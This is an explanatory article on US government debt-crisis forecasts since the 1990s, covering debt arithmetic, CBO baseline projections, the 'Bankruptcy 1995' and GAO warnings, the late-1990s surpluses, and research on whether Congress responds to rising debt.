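# Forecasts of a US government debt crisis since the 1990s: delayed, averted or mistaken

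## What a debt crisis is and how government debt grows

In most years the United States government spends more than it collects. It borrows the difference by selling Treasury securities, which it must repay after one month to 30 years. Economists usually measure the accumulated borrowing as debt held by the public, which is all federal debt owned outside the government's own accounts. This includes debt owned by the Federal Reserve, the central bank. (The $40 trillion in recent headlines is gross debt, which adds what the government owes its own trust funds, such as Social Security's.) The debt ratio is debt held by the public as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the economy's annual output. Economists compare debt with output because output is what a government can tax.

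Since the early 1990s economists, officials and investors have warned repeatedly that this borrowing would end in a crisis, often within a stated number of years. No crisis came on schedule, even though the debt ratio rose from about 50 percent of GDP to about 100 percent. Lenders did not end up charging more either. The inflation-adjusted yield on Treasury securities (the annual return investors get at the current price) was about the same in 2026 as in 2007, when the ratio was 35 percent, according to Econofact's *Federal Debt and the Risk of a Fiscal Crisis* (2026). Karen Dynan, a former Treasury official, wrote it with Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that makes budget projections for Congress. They still think a crisis will probably come at some point if policy stays as it is.

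Whether the warnings were early or wrong depends partly on what they predicted, and many were vague about that. Mitch Daniels, a former White House budget director, wrote in 2024 of a coming "cataclysmic reckoning". *Assessing the Risks and Costs of the Rising US Federal Debt* (Edelberg, Harris and Sheiner, 2025) quotes the phrase as an example of such warnings. It could refer to any of at least five things.

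### Default, fiscal crisis, inflation, austerity and slow loss

The plainest form of debt crisis is default, a failure to pay interest or principal on time. In Brookings' *What are the risks of a rising federal debt?*, a summary of their paper, Edelberg, Harris and Sheiner describe defaults ranging from a short delay on a few bonds to a deliberate refusal to pay the entire debt. They think deliberate default would do the United States more harm than good at any debt level now projected. Americans own about 70 percent of the debt, so most of the interest the government saved would be income lost by Americans. The government would also probably be unable to borrow for a while, and would have to cut its spending to the level of its revenue at once.

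A fiscal crisis is an abrupt loss of investors' confidence that makes government borrowing very costly or impossible, and it can happen without a missed payment. Edelberg and colleagues add that the jump in interest rates has to last, which rules out an episode like Britain's bond-market turmoil of 2022. In their Econofact paper, Dynan and Elmendorf describe how a crisis might run. News, or just a poorly received auction of Treasury securities, leads investors to demand higher rates. A large share of the debt matures every year and the government has to refinance it at the new rates, so its interest bill climbs quickly, the deficit widens, and investors' original worries seem more justified. Higher yields also mean lower prices for existing bonds, so funds and banks that bought bonds with borrowed money take losses and have to sell, which pushes yields up again. Lenders then lend less to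 households and firms, and a recession cuts tax revenue.

Nobody knows what debt ratio would set off a crisis. CBO's *Federal Debt and the Risk of a Fiscal Crisis* (2010) found no identifiable tipping point, because the foreign crises it describes started from different levels of debt. Argentina's crisis began in 2001 with government debt at about 50 percent of GDP. Investors first raised its interest rates by more than 5 percentage points, and within months rates were too high for it to borrow at all. The government stopped paying its debts, and GDP fell by nearly 11 percent from 2001 to 2002. Ireland's central government owed only about 20 percent of GDP in 2007. By March 2009, after bank failures had swelled the debt, lenders were charging Ireland almost 3 percentage points more interest than Germany.

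After warning of a "catastrophic budget failure", the economist Leonard Burman and colleagues asked prominent macroeconomists whether someone could build a model to predict when it would happen. The macroeconomists doubted it, Burman recalls fifteen years later in *Playing Budget Roulette Is A Bad Bet*. Models of debt crises in emerging markets are based on many past cases, but there is no past case of a crisis in the world's largest economy.

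Inflation can also reduce the real value of the debt. Lenders still get every dollar they were promised, but those dollars buy less. *What Would a Fiscal Crisis Look Like?*, by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a Washington group that campaigns for lower deficits, lists several ways this can happen: the central bank can create money to fund the government or hold interest rates artificially low, or regulators can require financial institutions to hold more government debt.

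Forced austerity means spending cuts and tax increases that a government makes in a hurry to win lenders back. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget roughly estimates that if the economy would otherwise grow by 2 percent, abruptly cutting the deficit by 5 percent of GDP would make output shrink by 3 percent, assuming each dollar of cuts removes a dollar of demand. The United States would need a smaller adjustment than that, though still a large one. Dynan and Elmendorf estimate that bringing the debt ratio back to about 100 percent 30 years from now would take roughly $500 billion a year or more in today's terms. Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook*, by Alan Auerbach and William Gale, puts the figure for a very similar target at about $707 billion.

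The last possibility is a slow loss of income. When people put their savings into Treasury securities instead of factories, software or houses, workers have less capital to work with over time, an effect economists call crowding out. CBO projected in 2025 that real income per person would grow by 47 percent between 2025 and 2055 with debt rising as expected, and by 52 percent with a stable debt ratio, according to the Center for American Progress' *Why the National Debt Matters More Than It Used To*. The difference is about $4,600 a person in 2055, though people would still be much richer than today. This kind of warning is hard to prove wrong, because it gives no date and the loss can be seen only by comparing actual incomes with what they would have been with less debt.

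Edelberg and colleagues think slow loss is the most likely outcome, and that a severe and lasting fiscal crisis over the next few decades is improbable. Dynan and Elmendorf disagree with them less than their gloomier tone suggests, because they also expect investors to absorb the debt without trouble in any given year. However, they set no time limit, and small yearly risks add up. The main disagreement is over politics. Edelberg and colleagues are reassured only if institutions stay strong and deficits are not vastly worse than projected, while Dynan and Elmendorf list political dysfunction among the reasons to worry now.

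### The debt ceiling is a separate danger

Congress sets a legal limit on total federal borrowing, the debt ceiling, and has to raise or suspend it every so often. If it failed to do so in time, the Treasury could run out of cash even while investors were still willing to lend. Most analysts expect the Treasury would then pay bondholders first, but Brookings notes that the Treasury's legal authority to do this is unclear.

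The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget cites a 2023 Moody's Analytics estimate that a default of only a few weeks would cut output by 4 percent, put 6 million people out of work and wipe out a third of the stock market's value. But such a default could happen as easily at a debt ratio of 30 percent as at 100, so it would not confirm a forecast that the size of the debt will drive lenders away. Edelberg and colleagues do, however, count brinkmanship over payments among their four possible triggers of a true fiscal crisis, since investors who have seen one default may demand higher interest for the risk of another.

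### How the debt ratio grows

Most of the warnings rest on the same calculation, which uses the debt ratio and three other quantities: the average interest rate on the debt (r), the growth rate of GDP (g), and the primary deficit, which is non-interest government spending minus revenue, expressed here as a percentage of GDP.

Over a year, interest multiplies last year's debt by 1 + r, and the primary deficit adds new borrowing. GDP, over the same year, grows by a factor of 1 + g. Dividing the debt by GDP gives:

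debt ratio = (1 + r)/(1 + g) × last year's ratio + primary deficit

Subtracting last year's ratio from both sides leaves the yearly change:

**change in debt ratio = (r − g)/(1 + g) × last year's ratio + primary deficit**

*A Practical Guide to Public Debt Dynamics, Fiscal Sustainability, and Cyclical Adjustment* (Escolano 2010), an International Monetary Fund manual, derives the same equation and shows that it gives the same answer whether r and g both include inflation or both exclude it. The answer is wrong if only one of them includes inflation. The equation leaves out borrowing and asset sales that bypass the budget, though these are usually small.

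If g is above r, growth shrinks the old debt relative to the economy faster than interest enlarges it, and a government can run a primary deficit every year without the ratio rising forever. Something like this happened after the Second World War. Elmendorf explained at a Harvard Kennedy School panel in 2026 that the budget was roughly balanced and the debt in dollars barely changed while the economy grew, so the ratio fell.

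If the debt ratio is 100 percent, the primary deficit is 2.6 percent of GDP, r is 3.5 percent and g is 6 percent, the ratio rises to 100.2 percent after a year. The first three figures are close to the actual ones. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (Swagel 2026) gives a debt ratio of 101 percent and a primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP for 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported an average interest rate of 3.3 percent in February. For every $100 of debt and $100 of GDP, interest adds $3.50 to the debt and the primary deficit adds $2.76, which is 2.6 percent of the new GDP of $106. Debt is then $106.26. Because g exceeds r, growth lowers the ratio by more than interest raises it, and this net reduction is proportional to the ratio. It therefore increases as the ratio rises, until at about 110 percent it offsets the primary deficit and the ratio stops rising.

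| r | g | Rise in the first year | Ratio after 30 years | Where the ratio settles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5% | 6% | 0.2 points | 105% | 110% |
| 3.5% | 4% | 2.1 points | 159% | 541% |
| 5% | 4% | 3.6 points | 223% | never |

The middle row is closest to the official outlook, since Swagel's figures imply that GDP will grow by just under 4 percent a year, including inflation, over the next decade. Lowering growth by two points raises the level at which the debt ratio settles from 110 percent to 541 percent. The higher figure has little practical meaning, because the ratio would need more than 140 years at these rates to get even halfway there, and r would not stay constant for that long. According to the Center for American Progress, CBO assumes that each extra point on the debt ratio raises long-term interest rates by 0.02 points. Under that assumption, the half-point margin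 between r and g disappears by the time the ratio reaches 125 percent and the government has refinanced its older bonds.

Auerbach and Gale find that r passes g by 2031 in CBO's projections. The bottom row shows what happens when r is above g. The debt ratio rises by more each year, from 3.6 points in the first year to 4.7 in the thirtieth, even with r fixed at 5 percent. If the larger debt also pushes r up, the result is a debt spiral, in which higher interest payments add to the debt and raise r further.

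It is tempting to treat that crossing as the start of the crisis, but the record does not support this. Escolano's figures for the United States from 1991 to 2008 put r at 5.9 percent on average and g at 5.2, and the debt ratio was lower in 2007 than it had been in the early 1990s. Primary surpluses made up the difference. In the bottom row of the table, a surplus of about 1 percent of GDP would hold the ratio at 100 percent. What r above g does is take away the option of running primary deficits indefinitely. (Escolano, writing in 2010, treated an r about 1 percent above g as the normal long-run assumption for rich countries, which helps to explain why so many economists of that time thought large deficits could not go on.)

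In theory, the same arithmetic implies a limit beyond which a country can't stabilize its debt ratio. Above that limit, even the largest primary surplus the country can sustain is too small to stop the ratio from rising indefinitely. Suppose Congress could sustain a primary surplus of 3 percent of GDP, with g at 4 percent. If r is 5 percent, the limit is a debt ratio of about 310 percent; if r is 6 percent, it is about 155 percent. Nobody knows the largest surplus American voters would accept, or what r will be in twenty years, so nobody can compute the limit. Lenders have to guess, and those who guess too low will stop lending before the debt reaches the actual limit.

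### Why a government that owes dollars can always pay

The United States owes its debt in dollars, which the Federal Reserve can create. If private investors refused to buy Treasury securities at a tolerable interest rate, the Federal Reserve could buy them with new money, and the Treasury would have the cash to meet every payment. Greece did not have this option in 2009 because it owed euros, which it could not create. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which opposes large deficits, therefore says that countries borrowing in their own currency are never technically required to default, although some have. The economist Emil Verner, in a Hoover Institution video, says that an American debt crisis would most likely look like a spike in interest costs, potentially with a spike in inflation, and would not necessarily involve a default.

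This power is very useful in a panic. When investors sell mainly because they fear that others will sell, a buyer with unlimited funds can end the run. The Federal Reserve bought Treasury securities on a huge scale during the market turmoil of March 2020. Its power helps less when investors are worried about the budget itself. Burman points out that most federal borrowing is short-term, so the Federal Reserve might have to buy many trillions of dollars of debt every year. That much new money would tend to raise prices, especially near full employment. The Federal Reserve could fight the inflation by raising interest rates, but that would risk a recession and a larger interest bill for the Treasury, which pays those rates too.

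Inflation is also a poor way to get rid of debt, because it works only while lenders don't expect it. If inflation in the middle row of the table is 5 points higher than anyone expected, growth in dollar terms goes from 4 to 9 percent, while r stays at 3.5 percent because the government sold its bonds earlier. The debt ratio then falls by 2.4 points in a year instead of rising by 2.1. Once lenders expect the inflation and the old bonds have matured, r is 8.5 percent and the ratio again rises by 2.1 points a year, because the government still runs a primary deficit. Brookings argues that even if inflation could eliminate the whole accumulated debt, most of the fiscal problem would remain, because it lies mostly in future gaps between revenue and non-interest spending.

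So predictions that the United States will be unable to pay its debt are wrong about how a crisis would happen, but that objection doesn't apply to predictions that lenders will lose money through inflation.

### Baseline projections and forecasts

Many warnings cite CBO's long-term baseline projections, which currently show the debt ratio reaching 175 percent in 2056. These projections estimate what happens if current law stays unchanged, and CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* says they "are not predictions of budgetary or economic outcomes."

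The baseline works this way because Congress uses it to measure what a bill would cost, which requires a fixed starting point. If CBO assumed in the baseline that Congress would extend an expiring tax cut, a bill to extend it would appear to cost nothing. Dynan and Elmendorf recount that the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee did roughly this in 2025 by declaring that the benchmark for that year's tax bill already included the extension.

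Assumptions about what Congress will do can change a debt forecast more than any economic event. In 2010, CBO published two projections of the debt ratio. Under current law, it would reach about 80 percent in 2035. If Congress extended most of the 2001 and 2003 tax cuts, kept raising Medicare's payments to doctors and made some other widely expected changes, it would reach about 180 percent. The gap is smaller today. Auerbach and Gale project 211 percent for 2056, compared with 175 percent in the baseline, by assuming that temporary tax cuts become permanent and that Congress maintains government services.

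Even the baseline does not always follow current law strictly, as the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Separating "Current Law" from A "Do Nothing" Baseline* explains. In the baseline, for example, Social Security keeps paying full benefits after its trust funds run out, although its dedicated revenue would not cover them. In CBO's 2023 report *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios for the Economy*, limiting benefits to that revenue lowers the debt ratio projected for 2053 from 181 to 132 percent.

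The economic half of a baseline, by contrast, is a forecast of growth, inflation and interest rates, and CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Small errors compound over thirty years. In the 2023 projections, debt in 2053 would be 137 percent of GDP if productivity grew half a percentage point a year faster than expected, and 228 percent if it grew half a point slower. If the average interest rate drifted below the projection by a further 0.05 percentage points each year, debt would be 143 percent of GDP, and if it drifted above at the same pace, 231 percent.

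A baseline can therefore be wrong because the economy did not develop as CBO expected or because Congress changed the law, and only the first is a forecasting error. Baselines also do not predict crises. CBO stops reporting specific results once debt passes 250 percent of GDP, and it says that even this level is not a tipping point, because it cannot predict whether or when an abrupt change would come. Anyone who uses a CBO debt path to date a crisis has to add their own assumption about when lenders will lose confidence.

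## Predicted bankruptcy, then predicted payoff: 1990 to 2001

Harry Figgie, the chairman of an Ohio company that made baseballs and fire extinguishers, and Gerald Swanson, an economist at the University of Arizona, put their predicted date for the crisis in the title of their book, *Bankruptcy 1995: The Coming Collapse of America and How to Stop It* (1992). Warren Rudman, a Republican senator, wrote the foreword. According to Wagner's *Industrialist Seeks End to Budget-Deficit Lying* (1993), Figgie told the Roanoke Times that he decided to write the book after President George H. W. Bush did not mention the deficit in his 1992 State of the Union address. He wanted it out by August to make the deficit a campaign issue. The book spent 36 weeks on the New York Times bestseller list and peaked at number 3, according to the Bestseller Observatory's *Bankruptcy 1995* page.

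### What was supposed to happen in 1995

Readers took different predictions from *Bankruptcy 1995*. According to its jacket, the country would have spent itself into bankruptcy "for all practical purposes" by 1995, interest would exceed all the government's tax revenue "in a few short years", and a disaster worse than the Great Depression would follow. Wiesenfeld (1992), in a letter to a magazine titled *U.S. Must Look Inward for Solution to Debt*, took from the book the narrower claim that individual income taxes alone would not cover the interest in 1995. *Is America Going Bankrupt?*, a Tony Brown's Journal television program with Swanson as its guest, advertised economic collapse "as early as 1995".

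Buckner (1992), who had skimmed the book, gave the mildest reading of it in an online post, *Re: Bankruptcy 1995*. In this reading, Figgie forecast only that the government would be insolvent by a company's standards by 1995, not that there would be a catastrophe that year. That forecast is hard to refute but predicts very little, so the claim about interest is the one worth testing. OMB, the White House budget office, explained in the budget for fiscal 1999 that a company's test of solvency does not fit a government, which can raise taxes.

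Buckner noted that many of the book's numbers came from the Grace Commission's *A Report to the President* (1984). President Reagan had asked the businessman J. Peter Grace to look for waste in government, and Figgie was one of the commission's co-chairmen. The commission worked with a forecasting firm, Data Resources, to project the budget to 2000, assuming policy would not change. The table compares the commission's projections for 1995 with the government's later accounts. Debt here is gross debt, and interest includes what the Treasury pays its own trust funds.

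| Fiscal 1995 | Projected in 1984 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deficit | $775 billion | $164 billion |
| Deficit as a share of output | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| Interest | $541 billion | $332 billion |
| Revenue | $2,089 billion | $1,352 billion |
| Gross debt | $6.2 trillion | $4.9 trillion |
| Gross debt as a share of output | 62% | about 65% |

Surprisingly, the debt in 1995 was about as large relative to the economy as the commission had projected (last row), but there was no collapse. American Heritage put the debt at 68 percent of output at the time; statisticians have since revised output upward. The commission had assumed 6 percent inflation, and actual inflation was about half that, so the debt and the economy were both smaller in dollars than projected.

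Even the commission's own numbers do not support the claim on the jacket. The commission projected interest of $541 billion in 1995, which would have been 26 percent of its projected revenue, and the share would have reached 43 percent in 2000. The narrower claim, about income taxes, looks close to correct if the commission's interest bill is compared with the $590 billion of individual income taxes actually collected in 1995. But that interest bill assumes that the government borrows at 11 percent, while the taxes came from an economy with lower inflation. Actual interest in 1995 was 56 percent of individual income taxes, or 39 percent without the payments to trust funds.

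Most of the debt reduction in the commission's forecast came from compounding. Grace told Reagan that a dollar of spending cuts would reduce the debt by $71 after 17 years. The calculation assumes that the dollar is saved again every year, that the yearly saving rises with inflation, and that the government avoids 11 percent interest on the accumulated savings. With 7 percent interest and 3 percent inflation, which are closer to what happened, the same formula gives about $40.

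Carlson (1985) had already made a similar extrapolation, calculating that if interest payments kept growing faster than the economy, as they had since 1977, servicing the debt would take all national output by 2013. Carlson doubted this would happen and suggested watching how the interest rate compared with the growth rate.

Jerry Jordan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, made the most useful contemporary test of Figgie's forecast. In *Introduction for speech to Institute for Humane Studies Forum* (1993), he promised to evaluate it. In *Federal Budget Trends and a Framework for Analyzing Deficits and Debt* (1993), he then split the growth of the debt into interest, net of the tax that bondholders pay on it, and new borrowing for everything else. In 1983, when the commission was at work, the debt was growing by 15.8 percent a year and GDP by 8.1 percent. By 1990 the debt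 was growing by 5.8 percent and GDP by 5.2 percent. Most of the slowdown in debt growth came from new borrowing for purposes other than interest, which fell from 10.2 percent of the debt to 1.7 percent.

The trend that Figgie extended to 1995 had mostly ended before he wrote about it. At the 1983 pace, debt held by the public would have reached about $6.6 trillion in 1995, but it reached only $3.6 trillion. The recession of 1990 and 1991 hid the slowdown by pushing debt growth back up to 8.2 percent in 1992, which made the old projections look current again. Jordan estimated that the commission's numbers implied a 1995 deficit of 10.9 percent of GDP, compared with 3.9 percent in the ordinary baseline, which was itself higher than the actual deficit.

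Figgie stood by his forecast. According to Wagner, he said in October 1993 that the deficit, including money borrowed from Social Security, would reach $640 billion the next year, and that an "actual debt" of $7 trillion would exceed GDP in 1995. Gross debt, which includes the borrowing from Social Security, grew by about $290 billion in fiscal 1994.

In 1995 the economy grew, unemployment stayed below 6 percent, and the 10-year Treasury yield fell from nearly 8 percent in January to under 6 percent in December. The nearest thing to a default came from a political dispute over the debt ceiling. In September, Domenici (1995) warned in a Senate speech, *A Balanced Budget*, that the Treasury would reach the ceiling within weeks. Republicans in Congress used the deadline in a budget fight with President Clinton, and the Treasury kept paying its bills by drawing on government trust funds.

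This projection went wrong because it assumed debt would keep growing faster than the economy, when the gap between their growth rates had already closed. Murray (2016), a writer for financial advisers, concluded more broadly that apocalyptic projections rely on extrapolation, "which always turns out to be wrong". That is too sweeping, because every long-range budget projection extrapolates something, and the Grace Commission's projected debt ratio was nearly right.

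### GAO's simulation of doing nothing

The General Accounting Office (GAO), the congressional audit agency, published a more careful warning, *Budget Policy*, in June 1992. The agency's head, Charles Bowsher, explained the findings to senators that month and again in March 1993.

GAO had adapted a growth model from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In the model, deficits crowd out private investment, although foreign capital replaces about a third of the lost savings. The next year the economy has less capital, so it produces less and yields less tax revenue, and the government owes more interest. Both effects widen the next deficit, and the cycle repeats. GAO added the retirement of the baby boomers from about 2010 and the rising cost of health care, which would raise federal spending on Medicare and Medicaid from 2.8 percent of output in 1990 to about 7 percent in 2020.

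If policy did not change, by 2020 the deficit would reach 20 percent of output, interest would take more than 30 percent of federal spending, and the economy would be shrinking. But Bowsher (1993), in *Budget Policy*, testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, said that GAO did not believe this could happen, because if Congress did not act on its own initiative, "a financial crisis would force us to act" before then. In the record of the June hearing, the Senate Finance Committee's *Long-Term Impact of the Federal Deficit on the U.S. Economy* (1993), Bowsher suggested that foreign investors might withdraw their money, for example.

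Figgie's forecast could fail by the end of 1995, and it did. GAO's could not fail so easily. It put no date on the crisis, except that it would come before deficits got to 20 percent of output, and it offered Congress a way out. The only thing it ruled out was that nothing would change for 28 years. (The deficit in 2020 was in fact about 15 percent of GDP, but that was because of the pandemic. The year before, it had been under 5 percent.)

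GAO also simulated a path, "muddling through", that is easier to check against what happened. In it, Congress held the deficit to 3 percent of output every year. Bowsher told the senators that this would only postpone the confrontation, and that interest would cost nearly $400 billion a year by 2020, in 1992 dollars. Deficits from 1993 to 2019 did average about 3 percent of GDP, though they varied much more from year to year than in GAO's simulation. Net interest in 2020 was about $345 billion, or roughly $200 billion in 1992 dollars. That was about half what GAO expected, even though debt had climbed to about 100 percent of GDP. GAO had assumed that the government would pay 7.8 percent interest on its debt indefinitely, but the actual rate was far lower.

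By then the deficit had become a leading political issue. The Cleveland Fed's *Federal Credit and Insurance Programs* (1992) described "a growing obsession" with federal borrowing and cited Ross Perot's presidential candidacy as a sign of it. Perot, a Texas businessman who campaigned with charts of the debt, won 19 percent of the vote that November. Rudman, the former Democratic senator Paul Tsongas and the banker Peter Peterson founded the Concord Coalition the same year to push for a balanced budget.

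In 1994 Senators Bob Kerrey and John Danforth led a bipartisan commission on entitlements, the benefit programs whose spending rises automatically. The commission warned that entitlements and interest would consume all federal revenue by 2012, but its members could not agree on what to do. The forecast nearly came true. Entitlements and interest took about 92 percent of revenue in 2012, and they had exceeded it in 2009, when a recession cut tax receipts. The government borrowed the money for everything else without difficulty.

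### How the deficit disappeared

The federal government ran a deficit of $290 billion in 1992. In 1998 it ran its first surplus since 1969, and the surplus reached $236 billion in 2000. The debt ratio fell from nearly 50 percent in 1993 to about 32 percent in 2001.

Congress passed three large budget laws in the decade. The first, in 1990, raised taxes, capped annual appropriations, and required Congress to pay for new tax cuts and benefits with savings elsewhere. Bush had promised not to raise taxes, and signing the law hurt his chances of re-election. CBO estimated that it would cut deficits by a total of almost $500 billion from 1991 to 1995. Public Sector Consultants (1993), a Michigan research firm, calculated that without the law the 1995 deficit would be at least $120 billion higher than the projection at the time.

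The law still looked like a failure at first. The official estimate of the 1995 deficit rose from $29 billion after the law passed to $284 billion by 1993, partly because of the recession. Clinton signed the second law in August 1993. It raised the top income tax rate from 31 to 39.6 percent and extended the spending caps. No Republican voted for it. *The Budget Reconciliation Act of 1993* (Altig and Gokhale, 1993) described it as the fiscal blueprint for the next five years. CBO expected it to reduce deficits by $433 billion over five years, according to GAO's *Deficit Reduction* (1994).

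Its details were very similar to those of the 1990 law, which made some economists suspicious. The Cleveland Fed's *Back to the Future* (1994) asked whether it would disappoint in the same way, or whether recent budget history showed that it is "better to be lucky than good". The 1995 deficit came in at $164 billion, after forecasts over the previous five years had put it first at $29 billion and then at $284 billion.

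The third law, the Balanced Budget Act of 1997, limited Medicare payments and came with a tax cut. It gets more credit than it deserves for balancing the budget. GAO's *Budget Issues* (1997) cites a CBO estimate of $23 billion for that year's deficit, so more than nine-tenths of the 1992 deficit had disappeared before the law could have any effect. CBO expected the new law and the strong economy to balance the budget in 2002, but the budget was already in surplus in 1998.

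From 1992 to 2000 the budget balance improved by 6.8 percent of GDP. Higher revenue accounted for 3.0 points and lower spending for 3.8. Defense accounted for 1.8 points of the spending decline, because military budgets grew more slowly than the economy after the Cold War ended. Interest accounted for 0.9 points, and everything else, including the end of the savings-and-loan bailout, for 1.1.

Most of the extra revenue came from individual income taxes, and tax rates explain only some of it. Output per hour of work grew by about 1.5 percent a year from the early 1970s to 1995, and nearly twice as fast in the years after. James Galbraith, writing in The American Prospect (2005), gives much of the credit to Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, who let unemployment fall instead of continuing to raise interest rates to head off inflation. Wages, profits and stock prices rose.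 Taxes on capital gains rose from $36 billion in 1994 to $127 billion in 2000, according to the Treasury.

GAO's figures give a partial measure of how much Congress contributed to the surplus. GAO attributed about 25 percent of the recent improvement in CBO's estimates to policy and most of the rest to the economy. It did not give a starting date for the comparison, and the policy share would exclude any law already included in the estimates at that date. The share therefore probably excludes the 1990 law.

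Whether the budget laws helped cause the boom is also disputed. Smaller deficits might have encouraged investment by lowering interest rates, in which case policy deserves some of the 75 percent attributed to the economy. In *A squandered legacy* (Prospect, 2004), a former chief economic adviser to Clinton recalls that observers on both left and right gave deficit reduction at least partial credit for the economy's performance. In another Senate speech, *Economic Issues*, Domenici (2000) rejected the Democrats' claim that the 1993 tax increase had made the economy strong.

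The timing suggests that luck accounted for much of the improvement. In a late 1995 speech in the Congressional Record, a senator cited CBO's projection of a $288 billion deficit for 2000, which already included the effects of the 1993 law. The actual result was $524 billion better, but the 1997 laws were expected to save only a little over $100 billion net over their first five years in total.

### What GAO's updates changed

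GAO reran its simulation in 1995 and 1997, each time assuming that Congress would make no further policy changes. The results therefore show how much the starting fiscal position had shifted.

| Year of simulation | Inflation assumed | Interest rate assumed | Deficit reaches 20% of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 4.0% | 7.8% | 2020 |
| 1995 | 3.4% | 7.2% | 2024 |
| 1997 | 2.7% | 5.1% | nearly 2050 |

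Between the first two versions of the simulation, the interest rate and inflation fell by the same amount, so the real interest rate did not change. The 1997 version lowered the real rate from 3.8 to 2.4 percent and started from a budget close to balance. After five years of events, the projected disaster came about thirty years later than first forecast. CBO's long-term projections of 1997 and 1998 improved similarly.

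The aging population and the cost of health care remained problems. In February 1994 GAO had told Senator Paul Simon that the new budget law had cut the deficit CBO projected for 2003 from 6.8 to 3.1 percent of GDP, but that deficits would start growing again after 1998. In the 1997 simulation, surpluses last about a decade and deficits return in 2012, once the baby boomers begin to retire. The debt ratio falls to about 20 percent in 2015, returns to 50 percent in the late 2020s and passes 200 percent by 2050.

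GAO meant this projection to illustrate a danger, but its first twenty years were far too optimistic. Deficits returned in 2002, ten years earlier than projected, and by 2015 debt was about 73 percent of GDP, mostly for reasons other than retirement.

### The projected payoff of the debt

In January 2001 CBO projected surpluses totaling $5.6 trillion over fiscal years 2002 to 2011. The annual surplus would grow from $281 billion in 2001 to $889 billion in 2011. By 2006 the Treasury would have paid off all the debt it could redeem, leaving mainly long-term bonds whose owners did not want to sell them early.

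The projected surpluses grew partly because of the rules for a baseline. Revenue was at a record share of GDP and would stay high under existing law. The baseline assumed that appropriations would grow only with inflation, so they shrank every year as a share of a growing economy. Each surplus also reduced the debt, and therefore the next year's interest. Compounding in the opposite direction, with deficits adding to debt and interest, had produced the Grace Commission's projection of a $13 trillion debt in 2000.

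Greenspan told the Senate Budget Committee that month that once the debt was gone, any further surplus would have to go into private assets such as stocks, and he doubted that the government could invest the money without political interference. He preferred to reduce the surpluses before then, ideally through tax cuts. He also suggested making the cuts conditional on the surpluses appearing, but Congress did not do so. *Life After Debt*, a government paper from 2000 that NPR published in 2011, addressed another concern, how financial markets would manage without Treasury securities. In October 2001 the Treasury stopped selling 30-year bonds, and it did not resume until 2006.

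By then the surpluses had begun to vanish. Stock prices had been falling since 2000, and revenue from capital gains taxes fell by more than half in two years. A recession began in March 2001, and in June President George W. Bush signed a tax cut with an official cost of $1.35 trillion over ten years. After the attacks of September 11, Congress increased spending on defense and security. CBO had projected a surplus of $313 billion for fiscal 2002, but the government ran a deficit of $158 billion. Within a year of its original projection, CBO had cut the projected ten-year surplus from $5.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion.

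CBO reported in 2012 that the government had run deficits of $6.1 trillion instead of the projected surpluses of $5.6 trillion, a swing of $11.7 trillion. More than two-thirds of the swing came from new laws and the interest on the borrowing they required. These laws cut taxes, funded the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, created a Medicare drug benefit, increased other spending, and responded to the recession of 2008 and 2009. The rest, a little over $3 trillion, came from a weaker economy and technical errors, such as overestimating how much tax a given amount of income would yield.

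Even if Congress had passed no new laws, the surpluses would have been less than half of what CBO projected. But forecasting errors and new laws were less separate than the accounting makes them look, since Congress passed the 2009 stimulus because of the recession. The projection also helped persuade Congress to pass the 2001 tax cut, whose supporters argued that the government was taking in more money than it needed.

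### Wrong or heeded

In 2004 Swanson published a sequel to *Bankruptcy 1995*, and Tucson Weekly asked what had prevented the calamity. Swanson credited the tax increases of 1990 and 1993 and slower spending growth after Republicans won Congress in 1994. On this account, the forecast was sound and the country avoided the outcome by changing policy.

This defense of the book does not work. The 1990 law was two years old when the book came out, so the forecast should have included its effects. The laws were also too small to make the difference. If Congress had passed neither the 1990 law nor the 1993 law, and the government had lost all ten years' worth of savings by 1995, an assumption generous to Figgie, the debt would have been about $930 billion larger. At 7 percent, that would have added $65 billion to the interest bill, bringing it to about $400 billion. Individual income taxes might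 have been $540 billion instead of $590 billion. Interest would still have taken only about three-quarters of them, and a much smaller share of all revenue.

The case that Congress heeded GAO is stronger. Bowsher asked for early action and Congress took some, although by the agency's own figures the economy accounted for most of the improvement in the budget. It is harder to say whether the warnings caused Congress to act. Figgie did not think so at the time. He complained two months after Clinton signed the 1993 law that politicians were giving the debt "lip service".

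In *The Behavior of U.S. Public Debt and Deficits* (1998), the economist Henning Bohn tested more systematically whether Congress responds to debt. He compared the US primary surplus in each year from 1916 to 1995 with the debt ratio at the start of that year, after allowing for wars and recessions, which temporarily raise deficits. The primary surplus was higher when debt was higher, by about 5 cents a year for each extra dollar of debt.

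Five cents is enough to prevent a debt spiral in most circumstances. With r (the interest rate on the debt) at 5 percent and g (the growth rate) at 4 percent, an extra 10 points of debt would add about 0.1 points to the ratio in the next year, while the five-cent response Bohn found would subtract 0.5. About 4 percent of the extra debt would therefore disappear each year, and half would be gone in about 17 years. As long as r exceeds g by less than about 5 points, the ratio tends to return to a normal level instead of rising without limit.

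This helps explain why extrapolating from a bad decade gives such poor forecasts. Someone who assumes unchanged policy leaves out a response that Congress had shown, on average, for eighty years. The same response makes warnings hard to score, because a warning that Congress heeds will look mistaken afterward. But Bohn's eighty-year average is a poor guide to how long Congress might wait in a particular case, and it doesn't show that any particular warning prompted Congress to act. The response also can't go on forever, because at some debt ratio the required surplus would be more than voters will accept.

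In *Robust Fiscal Stabilization* (2025), Alan Auerbach and Danny Yagan tested whether Congress still passes laws that reduce deficits after the budget outlook gets worse. They used CBO's revisions to its projections, which separate the effects of new laws from the effects of the economy. They found that Congress tended to respond this way from 1984 to 2003, but they found no such response in the two decades since 2004.

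That period is short and includes a financial crisis and a pandemic, both of which gave Congress good reasons to borrow more. Interest rates were also very low for much of the time, so a larger debt did not produce the larger interest bills that had worried legislators in 1990 and 1993. Perhaps Congress would respond again if interest became painful enough. David Walker, who succeeded Bowsher at GAO, and the economist Steve Hanke doubt it. In *America's national debt is heading to 175% of GDP* (2026), they argue that no president has the will to stop the rise in the debt.

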